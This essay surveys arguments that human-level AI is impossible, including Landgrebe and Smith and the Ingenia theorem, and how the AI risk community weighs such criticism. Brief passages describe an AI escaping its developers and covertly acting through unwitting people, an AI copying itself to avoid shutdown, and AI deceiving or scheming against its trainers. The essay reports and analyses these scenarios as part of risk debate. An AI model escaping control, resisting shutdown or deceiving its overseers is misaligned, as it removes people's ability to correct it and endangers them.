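Simon doubts that good approximations are always out of reach, and mentions that NASA has deliberately knocked an asteroid off course. Asteroids are much simpler than brains, though, so the example only weakly supports his point. In a longer paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) grants for the sake of argument that nobody can adequately model some complex systems, then asks why anyone building an intelligent machine would need to model them.

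Meteorologists can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do, even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit next week. Likewise, it may be impossible to build a program that always makes the choices you would make. That would be a problem for people who hope to upload themselves to a computer, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building a machine as intelligent as you, because such a machine doesn't have to copy anyone. Simon compares such a machine to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that the Wu-Tang Clan used to make music even though it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

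The computer scientist William Rapaport makes a similar point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, arguing that a perfect emulation may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. He adds that the book shows only that human-level AI is impossible in practice, given the mathematics people use now.

Landgrebe and Smith answered both critics in a journal symposium on the book. They told Rapaport that they had never asked for perfection. In their view, nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence of a parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. They told Simon that a computer can produce output resembling that of a complex system without being one.

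Neither answer supplies the missing premise. AlphaGo's makers did not model a Go player's brain, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that it plays Go better than people do. They reply that it isn't intelligent because it can't solve new kinds of problems. That is a fair description of AlphaGo, but it doesn't explain why a machine that could solve such problems would have to be built like a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith do offer one general reason, which is that engineers can build a machine to meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Language models are a counterexample. Nobody can predict from equations what a new one will be able to do, so its makers train it and then test it. Elsewhere in their reply, they come close to conceding this when they say that tests of a machine need not be mathematical and that there is no mathematical model of how tyres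 slow a car.

### Coping with hurricanes

Simon finds another argument in Landgrebe and Smith's work, especially a 2021 paper. The argument is that people cope with a world full of complex systems, but a computer could cope only by modelling them, which it can't do. Simon asks what "cope" means. People do not predict next month's weather or next year's stock market. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion and muddle through. If coping means mastering complex systems, people can't do it either. If it means muddling through, a machine may be able to do it with rough models and rules of thumb, as people often do.

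Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument is flawed but said it was Simon's, not theirs. This is a little hard to accept, because their definition of human-level AI includes the ability to "cope with problems" about as well as people do. In 2026 they also wrote that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they called this intelligence. If a brain can do this without a mathematical model of its surroundings, they need to explain why a machine can't.

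They could say that only a complex system can respond in this way, but Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid, each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules are simple, but often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Simon also argues that neural networks have several of the seven properties during training. For example, they can be chaotic, and they get stuck in one region of possible settings.

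A different objection rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is unproven, and that a simulation would need the equations and the exact starting state for about 10^26 particles, which nobody could obtain. This is a good argument against trying to simulate a brain particle by particle. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, but for a brain that path is one person's life, and that person would be intelligent.

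### The second edition and a forecast

Landgrebe and Smith published a second edition of the book in 2024 or 2025 (their own pages give different years). It extends their arguments to language models and adds a chapter on the limits of physics and a discussion of practical know-how, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. They think no machine can acquire such know-how because nobody could ever collect suitable training data. Dreyfus said something similar about giving presents.

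In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith attack the evidence from test scores. They describe OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and some tests rejected correct solutions. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference answers, probably because the models had seen them in training. On a harder test that used private code, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that part of this gap comes from the harder tasks, and that bad tests don't show that an ability is missing.

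Landgrebe and Smith then expect machines tested on truly new material to fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) This forecast was wrong. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to find, came out six weeks later and could not have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore a logic system, but their forecast was about token sequences. It holds up better in messier settings than mathematics, such as unfamiliar homes, where robots still fail at many chores.

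Landgrebe and Smith's argument would not remove the risk even if it were sound. They expect "narrow" AI to transform technology, and they count ChatGPT as narrow because it learned from a finite amount of data. By that standard, a system that outperformed people at research, strategy and persuasion could still be narrow, and Carlsmith's version of the risk argument requires little more than that. They also argue that seeking power requires a will, which they say no computer can have. But as with Searle's point about malice, the risk depends on whether the machine behaves as if it had one.

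### A theorem about learning to be human

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation, but argue that machine learning cannot reproduce it in practice because the problem is intractable.

Suppose you want to invite as many of your acquaintances as possible to dinner, but all the guests must like one another. With 20 acquaintances there are about a million groups to check. With 100 there are about 10^30, and a computer that checked a billion groups a second would need about 40 trillion years. Better methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast for every pattern of likes and dislikes. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. The dinner problem belongs to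 a large family, the NP-hard problems, that nearly all experts believe are intractable, although nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She has perfect data and may use any learning method that anyone ever invents. They define her task, "AI-by-Learning", as follows:

- **Given:** a size limit K and a way to draw samples from a distribution D of situations and the behaviours people show in them.
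- **Task:** find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation described in at most n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin. If people might give 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a greeting, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a reasonable chance of finding such a program.

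Their "Ingenia Theorem" states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast method M could solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Take a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which consists of strings of 0s and 1s, each with the label 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to say which.
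3. Give these data to M as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviours.
4. Test the resulting program on new strings. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
5. So M would solve the puzzle quickly. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, so M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human but will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations".

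### The data in the proof are not human data

The weak point is the third step. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that M only had to work on human behaviour. In the proof, M receives data that may have nothing to do with people, and nothing in its description implies that it can handle such data. Similarly, a host who always finds the right dinner guests might fail when given a random list of a hundred strangers, but that would not show that the host can't give dinner parties.

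Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows that the same proof would also rule out tasks machines can already do. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done well since 2012. It would also imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

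Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players mostly make legal moves, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar. A learning method that suits this structure may succeed even though no method succeeds on everything. Chollet made a similar mistake when he used the no-free-lunch theorem against general intelligence. Children learn to behave like people from far less data than Dr. Ingenia has, presumably because they are born with brains suited to the task. Engineers may or may not be able to give a machine an equally useful start, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

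Van Rooij had stressed on social media that the theorem covers only distributions from which a fast program could draw samples. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows data that nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input quickly, but no known method can learn to predict the result.

One possible repair to the proof is to argue that some human behaviour is hard to learn because people with pen and paper can follow all sorts of procedures, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the task is unfair, because another person couldn't predict the result either. Guerzhoy claims only that whether human behaviour is learnable is still an open question.

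A fuller answer from van Rooij and colleagues is hard to find. Academics have cited them at least 24 times, and some later papers present the theorem as established.

The theorem is also hard to reconcile with current AI systems. It sets a very low standard, and chatbots easily meet it in ordinary conversation, where nearly all their replies are ones a person might give. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that the theorem is about how the difficulty grows, so success in simple situations doesn't refute it. But then the theorem doesn't establish when AI systems will start to fail. A one-page question already takes roughly 20,000 binary digits, and models answer such questions every day. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, and careful tests do find unhuman mistakes, for example with clocks.

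The risk argument depends more on what a machine can do than on how closely it resembles people. A pocket calculator differs from people at arithmetic because it is faster and hardly ever wrong. A machine that differed as much from people in how it planned and persuaded would fail van Rooij's test but could still be dangerous.

### How AI risk readers responded

The anonymous review on Astral Codex Ten, the rationalist Scott Alexander's blog, was a finalist in the blog's 2023 book review contest. The reviewer looked for the best technical book against the idea that AI will soon doom the world, and chose Landgrebe and Smith's. The review praises their research and explains the argument patiently, but finds that the book rests "very strong conclusions atop strong but leaky propositions". The reviewer considers it an open question how many of the brain's processes a machine would need to copy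 to be intelligent.

Many commenters on Astral Codex Ten were less patient. One had watched five minutes of a podcast with Landgrebe and Smith and read half of the review, and suspected that this was enough to understand their arguments fully. Another made the better objection that anything mathematically impossible for a computer must also be impossible for a human. Landgrebe and Smith have an answer, since they deny that the brain works by computing. To counter it, the commenter would need Simon's point that nobody has shown why a computer couldn't get the same results by a different method.

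The AI risk community mostly set the book aside. When somebody asked on LessWrong whether anyone had written a good review or rebuttal of it, the replies offered little more than a warm recommendation to read it and a link to an existing review. However, the Landgrebe and Smith website lists a later LessWrong review and an episode of Doom Debates about Landgrebe, and more than eighteen authors contributed to the symposium, according to the University at Buffalo's *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith*.

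A substantial reply to van Rooij and colleagues from the same community is harder to find. The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already answered arguments of this general kind in his essay "Complexity No Bar to AI". In a Hacker News discussion of it, one commenter noted that many problems are NP-hard in the worst case but much easier in the average case. This is also the main idea behind Guerzhoy's objection, but neither the essay nor the discussion was about the Ingenia Theorem.

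### Complexity and safety guarantees

The reviewer on Astral Codex Ten also suggested, half in jest, that Landgrebe and Smith had proved something other than what they intended. People often build things they don't understand, so complexity may prevent them from guaranteeing that an intelligent machine is safe without preventing them from building one.

This is more plausible than the book's own conclusion, because guaranteeing that a machine is safe is much harder than building one that works. A company can sell an AI agent that handles 99 tasks out of 100. To guarantee that the agent will never do serious harm, its engineers would have to rule out harmful actions in every situation it might meet, including ones nobody has thought of. A changing world makes that very difficult, even if it doesn't stop the agent from being useful.

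Landgrebe and Smith can't easily accept this reading, because they hold that every computer is a logic system and define logic systems as predictable. The reading works only if AI systems are complex in roughly the way Simon thinks they can be, or if the people and institutions around them make the outcome unpredictable.

Others have tried to turn the idea into mathematics. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes several barriers to making AI safe, with names such as "Can't Find It", "Can't Check It" and "Can't Learn It". Guerzhoy's question about which cases a proof covers applies to any proof that checking is intractable. If the proof covers only the worst possible system, engineers may avoid the problem by building systems that are easier to check. They may also avoid the limits that Alfonseca and colleagues drew from the halting problem in this way.

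Engineers can also aim for more modest guarantees. It may be impossible to prove that an AI system will give good advice in every conversation, but it is much easier to prove that a computer with no network connection can't send email.

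## How AI risk researchers seek out and weigh criticism

Astral Codex Ten's reviewer read Landgrebe and Smith to find the best technical case against the fear of AI doom. Others in the AI risk community have offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change their minds, and paid for a project in which sceptics argued with them for weeks. These efforts produced serious criticism, but little of it concerned bodies, situations or mathematical impossibility.

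### A close-knit community

Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

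Ahmed explained the study's origins in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting a great deal of money into an already tight-knit community. Some of the money bought computer science professors a term free of teaching, and they thought of it as just another grant. Ahmed had also seen forum users suggest playing down a project's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and funds much of the work on AI risk.

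The study is good evidence about how ideas spread in the community but weaker evidence about how well the community answers critics, because a close group with rich donors can still be right. The critics have close ties too. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that she had asked around for papers about power and AI that had not found a publisher, and that the authors then reviewed one another's work.

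Critics in that conversation also misdescribed their opponents. Émile Torres fairly pointed out that "existential catastrophe", as the community defines it, covers more than extinction and can include a future in which humanity survives but never achieves much. Jacob Metcalf, the other editor, went further and said that for these people existential risk "is humans continuing to exist". People who fear that AI will kill everybody don't hold that view.

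### What insiders say about it

When a LessWrong user posted the study's abstract and introduction, the few people who commented mostly complained about the long blocks of text. But some people in the community make criticisms similar to the study's.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is an example of criticism funded from within the field, since the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers, funders and company staff often live in the same few cities, and some share houses or marry each other. People who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally.

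David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others didn't know how to write that kind of paper, or were too busy. Working this way is defensible because universities long regarded the subject as fringe. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research also says that waiting three months for a conference is like waiting three years elsewhere.

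The drawback is that researchers can miss what others already know. Transformer quotes language researchers who complain that newcomers from AI safety "reinvent" existing methods for looking inside networks. It also describes a paper comparing research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for better experiments for that reason.

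*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct in response to Ahmed and colleagues, who noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Under the code, researchers should publish their materials and document their claims well enough for outsiders to check. This would help an outsider who doubts an experiment, but would do less for a philosopher who thinks the experiment rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence.

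Members of the community also disagree with one another more than its critics suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who were asked for their own views, including on the community's biggest mistakes. Among the mistakes they named were relying too much on theoretical argument and being too insular.

### A prize for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making foundation, announced a competition for essays that would change its beliefs about AI. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, wrote that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow". If so, the fund wanted to know before it spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

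The fund defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. Beckstead gave his own probabilities and said how much the fund would pay for arguments that changed them.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Worth $500,000 | Worth $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | Moving it to 10% or 45% | Moving it below 3% or above 75% |
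| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | Moving it to 30% | Not offered |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control ruins humanity's future | 15% | Moving it to 7% or 35% | Moving it below 3% or above 75% |

A philosopher who persuaded Beckstead that AGI was impossible would have pushed the first number below 3% and won $1.5 million. One who persuaded him that intelligent machines always have decent goals could have won the same sum by shifting the third number. The fund also offered $200,000 for an essay that became the standard critique of its position, even if it changed nobody's mind. A separate panel of successful forecasters could award some prizes too, because entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions on AI risk would admit a mistake.

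The competition was open to the critics in principle, but its format suited some better than others. Beckstead liked deductive arguments with clear premises and explicit probabilities. Lucas and Searle wrote numbered arguments, but Dreyfus drew on Heidegger, and his criticism would probably be hard to express in probabilities. Agre had similarly found that AI researchers wanted criticism in a particular form, that of a better program.

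Commenters on the announcement noticed other obstacles. The fund did not promise to read every entry and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones. One commenter recalled that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy competition had attracted almost no attention on the forum and were found only because the judges read everything. Others thought phrases like "you can roughly model me as" would put outsiders off, or objected to having to publish on the community's own forums. The current rules also accept essays published elsewhere.

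Another commenter argued that experts had already criticised the reports behind the fund's beliefs, with little effect. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, for example, had put the chance of explosive economic growth at "Like 0% low". Defenders replied that this made the reviews sound more hostile than they were. One sceptical reviewer had also called the report in question the most serious attempt yet to estimate when AGI would arrive.

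Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt before the deadline and the Future Fund's staff resigned, so nobody found out whether an outsider could win. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Some essays are still on the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page, including one by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who denied that AI would take over the world by playing "3-dimensional chess". They argued that the world is too unpredictable for superior long-range planning to be a decisive advantage. Suchman had a similar view of plans, though Barak and Edelman reached theirs through computer science.

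### The contest that did pay

Open Philanthropy ran a similar competition in 2023, which the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* calls a spiritual successor to the Future Fund's. It asked for new considerations about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries, and six winners shared $225,000 (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

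Two essays won first prizes of $50,000 each. Basil Halperin and two co-authors argued that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years. Investors who expected either outcome would have less reason to save, which would push rates up. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities that would cause its good behaviour to break down. Like Chollet's essay, Pope's attributes much of humanity's own leap to culture.

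The other four winners wrote about whether AI systems would deceive their trainers, what history suggests about takeovers, whether machines that imitate people are safe, and how to handle uncertainty in risk estimates. None of the six argued from embodiment, situated cognition or the impossibility of machine intelligence.

This doesn't mean the judges rejected such arguments. Perhaps nobody submitted a good one, since a critic who thinks the subject is silly is unlikely to spend a month writing for people who take it seriously. The judges did reward disagreement, as most winners gave reasons to be less worried. Schukraft says the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they did not accept.

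The post *AI safety prizes* advises anyone setting up a prize to choose a funder with "a very low risk of bankruptcy". In August 2026, a commenter on the post was more doubtful about essay prizes than before the Future Fund's collapse, but still thought other kinds of prize were worth trying.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more direct test of whether argument changes minds. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. This one ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy, and the institute published the results in 2024.

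The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

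| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| When AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

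After two months, the concerned group still thought a catastrophe was more than a hundred times as likely as the sceptics did. Many participants said the small changes in their views had not come from the arguments. The Munk Debate had barely changed its audience's views either, but the participants here had far more time, and each group could summarise the other's case well. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the groups were not a cross-section of opinion.

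The third row is the most relevant to the critics of machine intelligence. Contrary to Dreyfus and to Landgrebe and Smith, both groups thought it very likely that machines would overtake people at nearly all paid mental work this century. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics made a point close to Brooks's, that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. Others expected a long tail of tasks that would still require people.

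The best cruxes did little to narrow the disagreement, and the institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Another informative question for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds, so some of the disagreement may be social.

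The institute traced much of the rest of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that large mammals often died out when people arrived on a new continent. The concerned group was also readier to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of a machine doing something dangerous.

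A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the concerned group had no choice but to argue at length, because predicting a break with history requires a theory, while skeptics can simply point to history. Another commenter replied that this may explain why the arguments are long but doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that if such an argument fails to persuade smart people with a good record of prediction, that should count against it. The reply has force, although superforecasters earned their records on short-term questions, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to predictions about 2100.

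### What AI experts know about AI risk

The neglect is mutual. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked or published in machine learning, and 111 answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Many of them did not know the basic vocabulary of AI risk. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with standard machine learning concepts than their colleagues were.

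The people who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

That may be partly true, but the survey can't show it. People who find the risk implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary, and safety researchers learn it as part of their job. Knowing about instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and it accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. When respondents read a short passage about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. Some also seemed to know the idea without the term, since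 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence".

Respondents agreed with each other more than the public quarrels suggest, as 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 27% thought existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The safety researchers were much more likely than the academics to think this.

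Field based the survey's nine statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. None of the statements mentions bodies or addresses whether human-level machine intelligence is possible. If the interviews are representative, objections on these two points are not prominent among AI experts either. It is hard to find a comparable survey of how many AI risk researchers have heard of the frame problem or Suchman's photocopier study.

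### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. An online supplement answers objections chapter by chapter. The book and supplement are a good place to find the community's replies to philosophers, though the book is for general readers and names few of the critics.

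The paper gives the usual reply to arguments like Searle's, that the danger depends on what a machine does and not on whether it is conscious. Searle's defenders could still ask why a machine should keep pursuing the same outcome in unfamiliar situations. The paper answers that training a machine to succeed at hard tasks will make it persistent in this way.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a story to answer the objection that an AI without a body couldn't do much harm. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers and acts through money, computers and people who don't know whom they are helping. It needs human workers at first, so it doesn't kill everyone until robots can replace them. A sceptic can still doubt that each step would work.

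In answering Mitchell's view of goals, the book claims that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible and also addresses what is likely, which Mitchell's critics often failed to do. Evolution shaped people to like energy-rich food, but people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no energy in them. The authors expect training to go wrong in a similar way, giving machines tastes that match their makers' wishes only in familiar conditions. But this argument relies on an analogy between evolution and training, and Pope won a first prize for attacking a related use of evolution.

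The book responds much less to Suchman and Agre. It predicts that capable machines, unlike Pengi, will reason about distant consequences because doing so is useful. It does not examine Suchman and Agre's rival account of how skilled action works.

They also spend little time on whether general machine intelligence is possible. They point out that transistors are far faster than nerve cells and that software is easy to copy. These are reasons to think that a machine with human abilities would soon surpass us, but they don't show that anyone can build one. One of Field's respondents did not think neural techniques could ever produce AGI, and to a reader with that doubt, the book assumes the point in dispute.

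This complaint is partly fair. The title begins with "if", and the authors are entitled to assume that superintelligence can be built when they argue about what would happen if somebody built it. But they also want governments to stop the research everywhere, which makes sense only if the research has a real chance of succeeding. AI's recent progress supports their case better than anything they say to the philosophers.

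In one chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the current state of AI safety engineering to alchemy. They fear that people will succeed in building intelligent machines before understanding what they have built. Dreyfus had made the same comparison sixty years earlier, but he thought the people he was criticizing would never succeed.

### The argument from a good record

Some defenders of the community point to its forecasts rather than its replies to critics. Matthews argued in 2026 that these forecasts have been more accurate than those of its sceptics. The cases above, including Brooks's and Chollet's talk of timelines of centuries, offer plenty of support for this claim.

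It is fairer, however, to compare forecasts that people made in advance on the same questions than to compare one side's best forecasts with the other's worst, which would prove little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave it 8.6%. AI did so in the summer of 2025. The experts were closer, but they had also thought it unlikely.

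A good record on timelines is strong evidence against critics who predicted that progress would stop. It is also a reason to listen to the community's next forecast, just as Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus deserved more attention because his criticisms of early AI had held up. It is weaker evidence about whether capable machines will have bad goals or seek power. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century, but they put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand.

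The record also doesn't show that the community's replies to philosophers are good. Searle and Lucas made almost no predictions about performance, so faster progress than expected can't refute them. Dreyfus did make predictions, but a forecaster can be right where he was wrong without having answered his argument. Someone could have won a bet made in 1965 that a computer would one day beat the world chess champion without any idea how a machine might tell a playpen from a fountain pen.
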